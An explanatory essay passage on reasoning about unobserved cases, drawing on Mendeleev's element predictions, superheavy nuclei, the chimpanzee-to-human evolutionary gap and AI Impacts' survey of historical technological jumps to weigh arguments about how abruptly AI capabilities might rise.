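Kulveit and Bensinger disagreed about systems that nobody had built, so neither could check his assumption. Nineteenth-century chemists made similar assumptions about elements that nobody had found, and later discoveries showed which assumptions were right. In 1869 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev ordered the sixty-odd known elements by atomic weight, which is roughly how many times heavier an atom is than a hydrogen atom. Chemical properties recurred as the weights rose, so he could arrange the elements in rows with similar ones in the same column. Some places in this periodic table had no known element. Mendeleev assumed that undiscovered elements belonged there, with properties between those of their neighbours.

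### Estimating an element from its neighbours

According to Mendeleev's textbook, a property of an element can be estimated by averaging the values for the four elements above, below, to the left and to the right of it. Scerri and Worrall (2001) examine this rule in detail in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*.

One empty place lay between silicon (atomic weight 28) and tin (118). Mendeleev called the missing element eka-silicon, from the Sanskrit word for "one". Its neighbour on the right was arsenic (75). The place on its left was also empty, so the nearest known element on that side was zinc (65). The estimate is then

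(28 + 118 + 65 + 75) / 4 = 71.5

Mendeleev published 72. In 1886 Clemens Winkler discovered the element and named it germanium, and its atomic weight is 72.6.

Mendeleev did not always follow the rule. For eka-boron, he considered boron too unusual and the heavier relatives too poorly known (Stewart, 2018, *Mendeleev's predictions*), so he relied mainly on calcium (40) and titanium (48), whose average is 44. For eka-aluminium, Scerri and Worrall calculate that the rule gives 70.9, but Mendeleev published 68 or 69 and never said why. His figures therefore depended partly on judgement.

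Lente (2019), in *Where Mendeleev was wrong*, compares the predicted atomic weights with modern ones. Dividing the predicted weights by the atomic volumes Mendeleev listed in 1870 (15, 11.5 and 13) gives the predicted densities.

| Predicted element | Found as | Predicted weight | Measured weight | Predicted density (g/cm³) | Measured density (g/cm³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eka-boron | Scandium, 1879 | 44 | 45.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
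| Eka-aluminium | Gallium, 1875 | 68 | 69.7 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Eka-silicon | Germanium, 1886 | 72 | 72.6 | 5.5 | 5.3 |

Mendeleev's successful predictions of density are more impressive than those of atomic weight. In 1869 he predicted elements similar to aluminium and silicon with atomic weights between 65 and 75, but any element between zinc and arsenic was almost certain to fall in that range. The densities of germanium's neighbours range from 2.3 g/cm³ for silicon to 7.3 for tin, so a density prediction could have been much further off. The French chemist Lecoq de Boisbaudran, who discovered gallium without knowing of the prediction, first measured its density as 4.7. He measured again after Mendeleev objected, and got 5.9. The second measurement is weaker evidence because Lecoq de Boisbaudran knew what Mendeleev expected, but later measurements agree with it.

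### Where the estimates failed

Mendeleev expected gallium to melt somewhere between the melting points of aluminium (660°C) and indium (157°C), but it melts at 30°C. The same neighbours had given a good estimate of its atomic weight, but an element's melting point depends on how its atoms pack together in a solid, and that can change completely from one element to the next.

Mendeleev also predicted elements that do not exist. The historian of chemistry Eric Scerri, whose count Stewart quotes, put his success rate at about half. Lente's longer list has 24 predictions, some from scattered writings, and chemists never found 14 of the elements on it.

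Five of the failed predictions were for elements with atomic weights between 140 and 175. Mendeleev expected heavier relatives of molybdenum, niobium, cadmium, iodine and caesium there, because his grid had places for them. Elements with weights in this range do exist, but most are rare earths, metals that resemble one another and do not follow the pattern of the columns. Stewart objects to counting these as five failures, since Mendeleev made one mistake about the structure of the table and repeated it. That is fair, but the same reasoning applies to his successes. The predictions of gallium, scandium and germanium all relied on one regularity in one part of the table, so they are not three fully independent confirmations.

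His strangest predictions were two elements lighter than hydrogen, which he included in a 1904 table. One was the ether, the medium that physicists had believed carried light. Mendeleev thought it might be a very light noble gas, an unreactive gas like helium or argon. The other, coronium, was supposed to explain a green line in the spectrum of the sun's outer atmosphere.

To estimate the weight of the ether, Mendeleev took the ratios between the weights of successive noble gases in his table: 1.56 for xenon to krypton, 2.15 for krypton to argon and 9.5 for argon to helium. Lente reconstructs the rest of the calculation. The ratio rises by 0.59 and then by 7.35, which is 6.76 more. If the next rise is larger by 6.76 again, it is 14.11, and the next ratio is about 23.6. Dividing helium's weight of 4 by 23.6 gives 0.17, which Mendeleev treated as an upper limit. This amounts to drawing a parabola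 through three points and extending it. Some parabola passes through any three such points, so the perfect fit was no evidence that the next point would lie on it.

Physicists later gave up the ether, and the green line turned out to come from ionised iron. In 1913 Henry Moseley's X-ray measurements showed that the elements are better ordered by atomic number, the number of protons in the nucleus, than by weight. Hydrogen has one proton and helium has two, so no element can come before hydrogen or between it and helium. Atomic weights rise by uneven amounts, so chemists could not tell from a wide gap between two weights how many elements were missing.

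### Three conditions of a good test

These cases suggest three conditions for testing a continuity assumption about something nobody has observed. The prediction must come before the observation, the new case must lie between known ones, and there must be independent reason to think all the cases are of the same kind.

Mendeleev's prediction of the ether failed even though he stated it in advance. The ether lay beyond every known element. The missing relatives of cadmium and iodine had known elements on both sides, but only the layout of his grid suggested that elements of the right kind belonged there. Gallium was also predicted in advance and lay between two known elements, aluminium and indium. Chemists had a reason besides atomic weight to expect it to belong to the same family, because aluminium and indium both form oxides with two atoms of metal to three of oxygen.

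Chemists could also check the rule before anyone found a missing element, by estimating a known element's atomic weight from its neighbours and comparing the result with the accepted value. Mendeleev's own example was selenium, whose neighbours are sulphur (32), arsenic (75), bromine (80) and tellurium (127.5). Their average is 78.6, and the accepted weight of selenium at the time was 79.

The same check fails for antimony, further down the table. Mendeleev gave antimony an atomic weight of 122, but the average for its nearest known neighbours, arsenic (75), bismuth (208), tin (118) and tellurium (125), is 131.5, nearly ten units too high. Antimony is close to the region where Mendeleev's predictions later failed, so the discrepancy was a warning. He could explain it away, however, because his table had an empty place between antimony and bismuth. If an unknown element belonged there, bismuth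 was too distant to count as a neighbour. A failed check alone therefore does not show whether the change is abrupt or an intermediate case is missing.

A break in the pattern can also mean that an accepted value is wrong. Chemists commonly gave beryllium an atomic weight of 14. Averaging its neighbours, lithium (7) and boron (11), gives about 9, and Mendeleev changed the figure to 9.4. Later measurements on a gaseous beryllium compound, which did not rely on the table, supported him. He also changed tellurium's weight, because the measured value put it after iodine although its chemistry put it before. Averaging antimony (122) and iodine (127) gives 124.5, and he entered 125. But the old measurements were about right, since tellurium's atomic weight is 127.6. He had treated both elements in much the same way, and independent measurements were needed to show that he was right about beryllium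 and wrong about tellurium.

### Does prediction count for more than fitting known facts?

Selenium's weight was already known, so it might seem weaker evidence for the table than gallium's. Philosophers have long argued over whether a theory gains more support from successfully predicting new facts than from accommodating facts already known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes the nineteenth-century dispute between William Whewell, who thought a theory could not predict something surprising by chance, and John Stuart Mill, who thought such successes should impress only the ignorant.

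Mendeleev is the stock example of successful prediction. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, claims that chemists became much more confident in his prediction of germanium after the discovery of gallium and scandium. Since two more elements added little to the 62 already in the table, Maher concludes that chemists were impressed because Mendeleev had predicted them.

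Maher explains why this might be reasonable with a story about coin tosses. One person sees 99 tosses, repeats the results and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another person predicts all 100 tosses beforehand, gets the first 99 right and has also predicted heads for the last. Most people trust only the second person's final prediction. The chance of guessing 99 fair tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so even someone who had put the chance that the second person had a reliable method at one in a billion should now be almost sure of it, and that is a reason to trust the final prediction too.

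Scerri and Worrall dispute the history. When the Royal Society gave Mendeleev its Davy Medal in 1882, it also honoured Lothar Meyer, who had an essentially identical table but had not predicted new elements. The citation praised the regularity among known elements and mentioned no new ones. Scerri and Worrall also reinterpret a survey by the historian Stephen Brush, who found that 43 of the 76 textbooks from 1871 to 1890 that discussed the periodic law mentioned the successful predictions. They take this to show that many chemists cared about the predictions, but not that they cared about them more than anything else.

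Their philosophical objection is stronger. Lecoq de Boisbaudran found gallium independently and could have found it in 1868, before Mendeleev published his table. It would be odd if the same element then gave the table much less support. Scerri and Worrall hold that a fact's support for a theory depends on whether anyone used the fact to set up the theory. Astronomers knew long before Copernicus that planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky. His theory explains this without special adjustment, because the Earth overtakes other planets as they all circle the sun, so the fact fully supports his theory. Ptolemy had to choose the speeds in his model to reproduce the motion, so it gives his basic idea little support. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall argues that Maher's account is best read as a less well-formulated version of his own.

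The noble gases show how one discovery can involve both kinds of support. Nobody had predicted them, and Mendeleev had to add a column to his table for them. But one gas was enough to fix the column's position, and the others then served as tests of it. Neon (atomic weight 19.9 in his 1904 table) falls between fluorine and sodium, and xenon (128) falls between iodine and caesium. Argon remained an exception because it is heavier than potassium, the element after it.

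If Scerri and Worrall are right, hiding a known element can be as good a test as waiting for a new one, provided nobody used its value to design the rule. This is hard to establish for selenium, because Mendeleev knew its weight and drew at least 65 versions of his table, so an outsider could not easily tell which details he had adjusted to fit which facts. He could not have fitted the table to a value that nobody knew. Predicting a value before it is measured therefore guards against hidden fitting, even if the timing itself adds no support for the rule.

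### Extrapolation with and without a mechanism

Researchers can only extrapolate about the heaviest elements, as they can about AI models larger than any yet trained. Beyond uranium, nuclei generally become less stable as they gain protons. The longest-lived form of uranium has a half-life of 4.5 billion years, compared with about 900 years for californium (98 protons) and 100 days for fermium (100 protons). Extending this trend suggests that elements with 110 or more protons would break up almost at once. Modelling the nucleus as a drop of electrically charged liquid gives much the same prediction.

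In the 1960s nuclear physicists predicted a region of longer-lived nuclei among still heavier elements. Protons and neutrons occupy energy levels grouped into shells, and a nucleus with full shells holds together unusually well. Physicists knew from lighter nuclei that shells fill at particular numbers, such as 50 and 82, and many calculations put the next full shells at 114 protons and 184 neutrons. They were extrapolating too, but from a mechanism that implied a break in the trend toward shorter lifetimes.

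Experiments have partly confirmed this. A form of copernicium (112 protons) with 165 neutrons lasts less than a thousandth of a second, while one with 173 neutrons lasts about half a minute. Physicists have not yet made a nucleus of these elements with 184 neutrons, and theorists still disagree about where the next proton shell closes, so the centre of the region remains untested. The elements' chemistry may also be unexpected. Stewart notes that in some studies flerovium, which is directly below lead in the table, appeared to behave like a noble gas. He suspects that chemists who predict an element's behaviour from its column may be repeating Mendeleev's mistake.

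### Norton's material theory of induction

John Norton's material theory of induction holds that facts about the subject justify each inductive inference. The theory explains why a universal rule such as "nature is smooth" could not have sorted the good estimates from the bad ones. In one of his examples, a chemist who has measured the melting point of a few samples of bismuth can conclude that all bismuth melts at that temperature, because bismuth is an element and samples of an element generally share their melting point. The same reasoning fails for wax because "wax" covers many different mixtures.

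Averaging neighbours fits Norton's account well. The steady rise in weight along the rows and columns in that part of the table justified the good estimate of gallium's weight. The averaging rule alone could not have justified it, because the same rule gave a bad melting point for gallium. Smoothness still matters on Norton's view, but scientists must establish it for each quantity and each region.

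The main objection to the theory is that it leads to a regress. If a fact about bismuth justifies an inference, someone must have inferred that fact from other observations, and that earlier inference needed its own fact to justify it. The chain must then go on forever, return to where it started, or end in a fact that no observation supports.

Norton replies that scientific facts support one another in many directions, like stones in an arch, rather than in a single chain, and that each step is an ordinary inference scientists can examine. For example, atomic weights helped chemists arrange the table, the table gave them a reason to doubt beryllium's weight, and measurements on a gas then independently confirmed the correction. Mutual support did not guarantee success, since measurements contradicted Mendeleev's correction to tellurium's weight. Norton's reply won't satisfy a sceptic who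 doubts all these facts at once, but neither would a universal rule of smoothness, because the rule would need a justification too.

The theory supports Bensinger's call to analyse each phenomenon by itself, but the analysis has to rest on facts. Someone who expects neighbouring AI systems to behave alike has to say which features of their workings make small changes in design have small effects, while predicting a break requires identifying a mechanism that would produce one, as nuclear physicists did with shells.

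## From chimpanzees to humans: one observed path to general intelligence

Facts about general intelligence are scarce because, as far as anyone knows, it has evolved only once. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives with similar brains, yet only humans have built cities and spacecraft. Yudkowsky and others take this as evidence that a small change in design can sharply increase ability, and that the same may happen with AI systems.

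### How far apart the two species are

Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, date the split between the human and chimpanzee lines to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. The review *Current Progress in Evolutionary Comparative Genomics of Great Apes* lists other estimates as high as 10.6 million. The disagreement hardly affects the argument, because even the oldest date puts the split in the last 2 per cent of the time since humans and octopuses shared an ancestor. That ancestor was a wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system, and it lived at least 560 million years ago.

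The human brain is about three times as large as another great ape's. About 16 billion of its 86 billion neurons are in the cortex, the folded outer layer, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*. The cortical count is uncertain, since three studies found averages of 10, 16.5 and 21 billion. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports that the human cortex has roughly twice as many neurons as those of other great apes, a difference of about 8 billion, with the same arrangement of layers. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* notes that the human count is about what would be expected for a primate with a brain that size. If we measure distance in doublings of cortical neurons, humans are about one doubling away from the other great apes.

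Humans evolved from their common ancestor with chimpanzees in many small steps rather than one jump. At 25 years per generation, six million years is about 240,000 generations, and children differ only a little from their parents. *Homo erectus* and other intermediate species have since died out, and nobody can plot their abilities because, in the words of *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities*, "cognition does not fossilize". The dispute is therefore about a steep change, and whether AI developers should expect a similar one.

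### Christiano's reply

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues that natural selection was barely working on the abilities that set humans apart. A chimpanzee's success depends little on making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so there may be simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at all three. Once these abilities began to matter for survival, selection could improve them quickly. It had neglected them because it cannot look ahead to what will help distant descendants, and because it acts on individuals, who gain almost nothing by passing on what they know. On this account progress is steady in whatever selection favours, but can be very fast in anything else. AI developers select for usefulness all along, so Christiano expects usefulness to grow steadily. (He has a separate argument that crude versions of an invention come first, and Yudkowsky and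 Christiano debated the whole essay in 2021.)

In his reply, Christiano concedes that small changes to an intelligent system can have very large effects, as they would if simple changes made a chimpanzee far better at accumulating culture. His claim is about the path developers take through the space of possible systems. He argues that developers who always push for usefulness will pick up the gains from such changes as they become available, before many have built up.

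### Ngo's two questions

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, divides this reply into two claims in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. The first is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. The second is that humans will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. He gives the first claim a 50 per cent probability and the second 30 per cent, and calls both figures very rough.

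Ngo considers three explanations for why other animals have so little culture. The first, to which he gives 40 per cent, is that culture is not much use to a species until its other mental skills are nearly human. He cites work by Lewis and Laland on how faithfully animals copy one another. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the expected number of individuals in a chain of learners, counting the first, is

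1 / (1 − p)

This gives 10 at 90 per cent, 20 at 95 per cent and 100 at 99 per cent. In a species whose memory improved slowly, culture could therefore become valuable quite fast, even if selection favoured it throughout.

A commenter objected that some skills, such as catching a fish, are much easier to copy than others, such as building a house. Each skill might therefore spread abruptly once animals could copy it well enough, while the number of skills in circulation grew gradually. Ngo thought this was a good point but replied that accuracy probably matters more when skills build on one another. If a technique requires ten others, a learner who copies each with 90 per cent accuracy gets all ten right 35 per cent of the time, while one with 95 per cent accuracy does so 60 per cent of the time. It is unclear from either point how abrupt the overall change would be.

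Ngo gives 45 per cent to the second explanation, which is Christiano's. A speaker needs a listener, listeners risk being deceived, and those who share knowledge may get nothing back, so selection on individuals may have done little to favour culture. Ngo doubts that this is the full story, because other altruistic behaviour faced similar obstacles and evolved anyway, perhaps by starting among kin. But he finds it plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills. He gives the remaining 15 per cent to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex to evolve without strong general skills already in place. In that case, an AI system might also gain some abilities quickly once it had the prerequisites, even if its developers had worked towards them steadily.

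Ngo bases his low figure for the second claim on the history of research. AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Minsky and Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons*. If a field overlooks an idea while computers improve, the idea may have a larger effect when somebody tries it. Developers may also be unable to specify what they want. They might train a system on tasks that are easy to score and hope that the skills carry over, as with GPT-3. Usefulness would then be a by-product of training, much as culture was a by-product of selection in Christiano's account, and could change just as fast.

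One commenter thought that Ngo was asking the wrong question, because evolution had been selecting for something other than culture rather than overlooking it. He compared evolution to a physicist who studies abstract algebra only when relativity requires it. The physicist gets steadily better at physics, but his algebra improves abruptly because he had not been trying to learn it before. On this view, even developers as clumsy as evolution would make continuous progress if they kept judging their systems by usefulness. This reasonably answers the charge that humans miss good ideas, but it doesn't address the case where developers score their systems on one thing and want another.

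Another commenter wondered why Ngo had moved only slightly towards a fast takeoff. If Christiano needs both claims, and they are independent with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.5 × 0.3, or 85 per cent. Ngo thinks the questions are closely related, and without independence the chance could be anywhere from 70 to 100 per cent. Even so, refuting Christiano's reply would only restore the original argument from chimpanzees, which might fail for other reasons. Ngo's answer was similar. He said that each further level of argument leaves out more of what bears on the original claim.

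Quintin Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that humans surpassed other animals for reasons specific to evolution. One possible reason is that most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and culture let humans keep part of that knowledge for the first time. Developers, by contrast, can already copy everything a trained model has learned to as many machines as they like.

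### Apes and small children on the same tests

Ngo's argument assumes that chimpanzees have good general and social skills but lack cultural ones. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested something close to this. They gave 16 physical and social tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks dealt with space, quantities and causes, and the social tasks with learning from a demonstration, communicating, and working out what someone is looking at or trying to do. If humans were simply more intelligent in general, the children should have outperformed the apes by about the same margin on both kinds of task.

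| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks, average | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to get a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Social tasks, average | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Following others' gaze and intentions | 65% | 40% | 36% |

Learning from a demonstration made up only three of each participant's 35 social trials, but it accounts for about two thirds of the children's lead over the chimpanzees in the social average, which weights the last three rows equally. The children also did better on three of the four tasks about causes. Herrmann and colleagues therefore acknowledge that the human speciality may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

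Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, reject the inference from such scores to evolved differences. They list nine studies, including Herrmann's, in which the apes and children differed in upbringing and in how researchers recruited and tested them. Herrmann's apes were 3 to 21 years old, and none was the children's age. Upbringing seems to matter a good deal. In an earlier study of whether participants could use a pointing gesture to find hidden objects, the children beat the apes on average, but the only two apes raised among humans did about as well as the children. Herrmann and colleagues found no correlation between shyness and the social scores, but that does not address the effect of years of practice with human gestures.

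Results from other animals make the battery harder to interpret. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave it to 18 macaques and baboons, which scored largely like the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. Either very different brains support much the same abilities, or the tasks are too coarse to detect the differences. If the tasks are too coarse, the similar scores of children and chimpanzees on the physical tasks are weak evidence that the two reason equally well.

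In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (2016), Forss, Willems and colleagues compared Sumatran orangutans with Bornean ones, which are less sociable in the wild. In zoos, under similar conditions, the Sumatran orangutans solved problems better. This fits the idea that selection for social learning also improves individual problem-solving, but it is a single comparison between two species that differ in many ways.

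If the gap in social learning is real, a fairly narrow early difference grows into a very large one as children learn what others know. But this supports Yudkowsky's and Christiano's views about equally, since both accept that a small change in an ape could have very large effects.

### Degree or kind

Charles Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals, though great, is "one of degree and not of kind". In a 2008 article called "Darwin's mistake", the psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli accept that humans and other animals are biologically continuous but argue that their minds are not. In their view, many animals notice relations between things they can perceive, such as two objects being alike, but only humans reason systematically about relations between relations, as in an analogy. They also argue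 that this difference affects nearly every area of thought and that language and culture alone cannot explain it.

Their proposal resembles Bensinger's point about multiplication, that anyone who has the method can solve the whole family of problems. Herrmann's physical scores seem to count against it, since an ability that shapes nearly all thinking should have put the children ahead there too. But children of two and a half may not yet have much of the ability, and several of the tasks require only finding a hidden reward. Leavens and colleagues would object for a different reason. They consider claims of human uniqueness premature, and their list includes three of Povinelli's earlier studies.

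Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli could be right about every living species even if there was no jump in ability during human evolution. Their evidence comes from living species, and the intermediates that led to modern humans are extinct. An early human who managed simple analogies half the time would have been one of these intermediates, and comparing living humans with living apes could not reveal that such people existed.

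### What to plot

The human case looks different depending on whether we measure what one person can do or what a society achieves. Herrmann and colleagues write that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human skills. That child would achieve far less than an engineer with a similar brain. Most of the progress from stone tools to spacecraft happened while brains changed little. It took many thousands of years and depended on population, writing and trade.

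Anyone who uses the episode to predict AI therefore has to say what they are comparing with an AI system's ability. If it is what one individual can work out unaided, the gap between humans and apes may be modest. The gap in collective achievement is much larger, but it is partly due to knowledge that accumulated outside anyone's brain. Today's language models already learn from a great deal of that knowledge, so they do not need to repeat the slow accumulation.

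### The observer at the end of the path

The episode is also a single, non-random sample. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, compare two hypotheses. Under "Non-hard Intelligence", a smooth path of small improvements leads from simple nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life produce such brains. Under "Hard Intelligence", there is no smooth path, and only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ produces them, by extraordinary luck. Under either hypothesis, anyone who evolves to ask which is true lives on a planet where evolution produced human-level brains.

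Philosophers have not settled how much human existence alone proves. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random member of some group of observers. If the group is "evolved intelligent beings", every member finds that intelligence evolved on their planet, so the likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is 1. The self-indication assumption adds that people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, which multiplies the odds of Non-hard Intelligence over its rival by 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people may object to reaching this conclusion with almost no evidence.

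Better evidence comes from species outside the human line, because observers could exist even if those species had never evolved. Octopuses, crows and elephants developed complex learning and tool use separately, so evolving these abilities from a primitive nervous system was probably not extremely hard. Shulman and Bostrom caution that such brains may work in ways that do not scale up, just as chess programs beat people at chess without being any closer to general ability. None of these animals reached human-level intelligence, although humans may have prevented this by taking over the planet first.

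The speed of the last stretch is also poor evidence that it was easy. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an illustration from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. In those cases, even a lock that would normally take a million years was picked in a fraction of an hour. Applied to evolution, this model suggests that there were fewer than eight hard steps, meaning steps that would each normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. Hard steps are also unlikely to fall close together. If there were seven over four billion years, the chance that any of the first six came within six million years of the last is about 6 × 6/4,000, or just under 1 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one hard step has probably occurred since the split from chimpanzees.

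A hard step is improbable, but it need not bring a large gain in ability. Christiano's simple changes would evolve easily if selection favoured culture, yet their effect would be enormous. So the model limits how much luck the human line needed after the split from chimpanzees, but gives little evidence of how steeply ability rose.

### How far the episode should move anyone

When some process selects systems for general ability, their ability might still rise sharply at some point (the steep hypothesis), or it might not (the gradual hypothesis). Humans came to achieve vastly more than their nearest living relatives within about six million years. Let n be the probability, before considering this observation, that natural selection neglected cultural ability until late in the human line.

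All the probabilities here are invented. If selection did neglect culture, the observation has a probability of 80 per cent on both hypotheses, because large gains were waiting either way. If selection had favoured culture all along, it has a probability of 60 per cent on the steep hypothesis and 5 per cent on the gradual one. The likelihood ratio in favour of steepness is then

(0.8n + 0.6(1 − n)) / (0.8n + 0.05(1 − n))

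The last column of the table uses 30 per cent instead of 5 per cent. Someone might choose the higher figure if they think the first species to accumulate culture tends to wipe out its closest competitors. Its members would then see a wide gap between themselves and their living relatives even if the path to general intelligence was gradual.

| Probability that selection neglected culture (n) | Ratio with 5% | Ratio with 30% |
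|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 2.0 |
| 25% | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.0 |

On the first set of numbers, someone who starts at even odds and is sure that selection always favoured culture should become 92 per cent confident in the steep hypothesis. Someone who largely agrees with Christiano, in the bottom row, should reach only 52 per cent. Ngo's 45 per cent for neglect cannot be used as n, because he already knew how human evolution had turned out. But if we start at even odds between the hypotheses and use the 5 per cent figure, an n of 25 per cent rises to 45 per cent after the observation, so the middle row is roughly his position.

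Most of the difference between 12 and 1.1 comes from n, and more facts about living chimpanzees' abilities would do little to narrow down n. Ngo proposed a thought experiment that would help much more, which is to breed monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation and see whether they advance more smoothly than humans did. He leaned slightly towards thinking their progress would be about as abrupt, while the commenter with the algebra example expected it to be much smoother.

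## Sudden jumps in the history of technology

The history of technology may be a closer guide to AI than the evolution of human intelligence, because inventors, unlike evolution, aim at what they build, and they have left records of many technologies. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collects such records to find out how often progress leapt far ahead of its earlier trend. Katja Grace led the work, and she and her colleagues kept adding cases until 2020.

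### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts calls an advance a "discontinuity" if it comes at least ten years earlier than expected from the previous trend, and a "large" one if it comes at least a hundred years earlier. Below, "jump" means any discontinuity, whether or not intermediate steps were possible.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains the calculation. For a quantity that has grown by the same amount each year, it is

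size of jump = (new value − last value) / yearly growth − years since the last value

In AI Impacts' example, a record had been growing by two units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. A new development now raises it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken a century at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. For exponential growth, the calculation uses the logarithms of the values. By this measure, a technology that makes no progress for a century and then gains exactly a century's growth at once has a jump of zero years.

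The researchers judged by eye where each trend began and whether it was linear or exponential. They also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning that it clearly departed from an established trend. If a trend consists of a few scattered points, it is not surprising when the next point misses the line. The Meidum Pyramid in Egypt was more than 1,000 years ahead by the formula, but it came only 40 years after the Pyramid of Djoser broke the old trend. It was unclear what to expect next, so Grace did not count the Meidum jump as robust.

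### Ten large jumps and 53 others

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten events that caused large, robust jumps.

| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | 8,500 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
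| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | 500 |
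| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Another 53 events caused smaller or less robust jumps. Five of those jumps were robust but represented less than a century of progress, and the other 48 events departed from trends too unclear for that to be remarkable. Grace's post first mentions 37 trends, but its summary and the main page both give 38. The latest version of the investigation, which AI Impacts updated in March 2021, has the same totals of ten and 53 events. It lists 88 jumps, up from 68 in an earlier version. There are more jumps than events because one event can cause jumps in several trends. Grace expects that the data still contain errors, but would be surprised if corrections added more than three events to the ten or removed more than three.

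Measuring an advance in years of progress at the earlier pace shows how surprising it was, but not how much it mattered. Beauvais Cathedral in France was about two metres taller than the previous tallest building still standing. That counts as a 138-year jump because the record had risen so slowly since prehistory, though the jump was not robust. A quantity that doubles every six months would have to grow about a millionfold at once to make a ten-year jump.

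AI Impacts looked at two AI trends and found no jump of ten years in either the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 or image recognition in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won a major competition. The chess trend was so smooth that a point four years ahead of it in 2008 stands out. The image recognition trend had only two years of data before AlexNet. In a fast-moving field, an advance worth four years of progress could surprise everyone and still be too small to count as a ten-year jump.

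### The first transatlantic telegraph

Until 1858, messages between Europe and North America went by ship. The fastest crossing averaged 10.98 knots in 1841 and 14.15 knots in 1856, an increase of about 0.211 knots a year. Then came the first cable, which could carry a message of 140 characters at the equivalent of 455 knots. The calculation is

(455 − 14.15) / 0.211 − 2 ≈ 2,085 years

This assumes that ships had been gaining the same number of knots each year. If their speed was instead growing by a constant percentage, the rate was about 1.7 per cent a year. At that rate a 32-fold increase takes a little over 200 years, so the jump is a tenth as large. We can't tell from fifteen years of slow growth which assumption is right.

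Whether a technology counts as a sudden jump depends even more on which quantity is measured. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* uses a 140-character message, a length it describes as somewhat arbitrary. The cable needed about 16 hours to send 98 words, and Grace calculates that anything longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The cable also failed within weeks. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) multiplies the amount of information a system can carry by the distance it can carry it, and finds no jump of even ten years' progress between 1840 and 2015. According to a 2023 note, that page contains uncorrected errors, though AI Impacts thinks they probably don't change the conclusion.

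The second cable multiplied the speed of a short message by 78, compared with 32 for the first. It counts as fewer years of progress at the previous rate only because the first cable had already steepened the trend.

Whether another of the ten events, the *Great Eastern*, counts as a jump depends on the shape of the curve used to forecast ship size. Warships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early and would drop off the list. That forecast would be an odd choice, since nobody could have built the ships it predicted, but the curve did fit the earlier data.

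### Why the totals are not a base rate

Twelve of the 38 trends that AI Impacts examined, or 32 per cent, contain at least one large, robust jump. The share among all technologies is probably much lower, because AI Impacts chose quantities that seemed likely to contain a jump. Before choosing, it collected about ninety suggestions, partly by offering a bounty and searching the web for abrupt graphs. AI Impacts therefore describes its figures as a loose upper bound.

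How much this inflates the share depends on how strongly the search favoured jumps. Imagine 1,000 trends, of which 44 contain a large jump. If researchers pick 12 of those 44 and 26 of the other 956, they end up with 12 jumps in 38 trends, which looks like 32 per cent when the true share is 4.4 per cent. In this example, a trend with a jump was ten times as likely to enter the collection as one without. In general,

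true odds = odds in the collection / selection ratio

where the selection ratio is how many times as likely a trend with a jump was to enter. The odds in the collection are 12 to 26.

| Selection ratio | True share of trends with a large, robust jump |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 13% |
| 10 | 4.4% |
| 30 | 1.5% |

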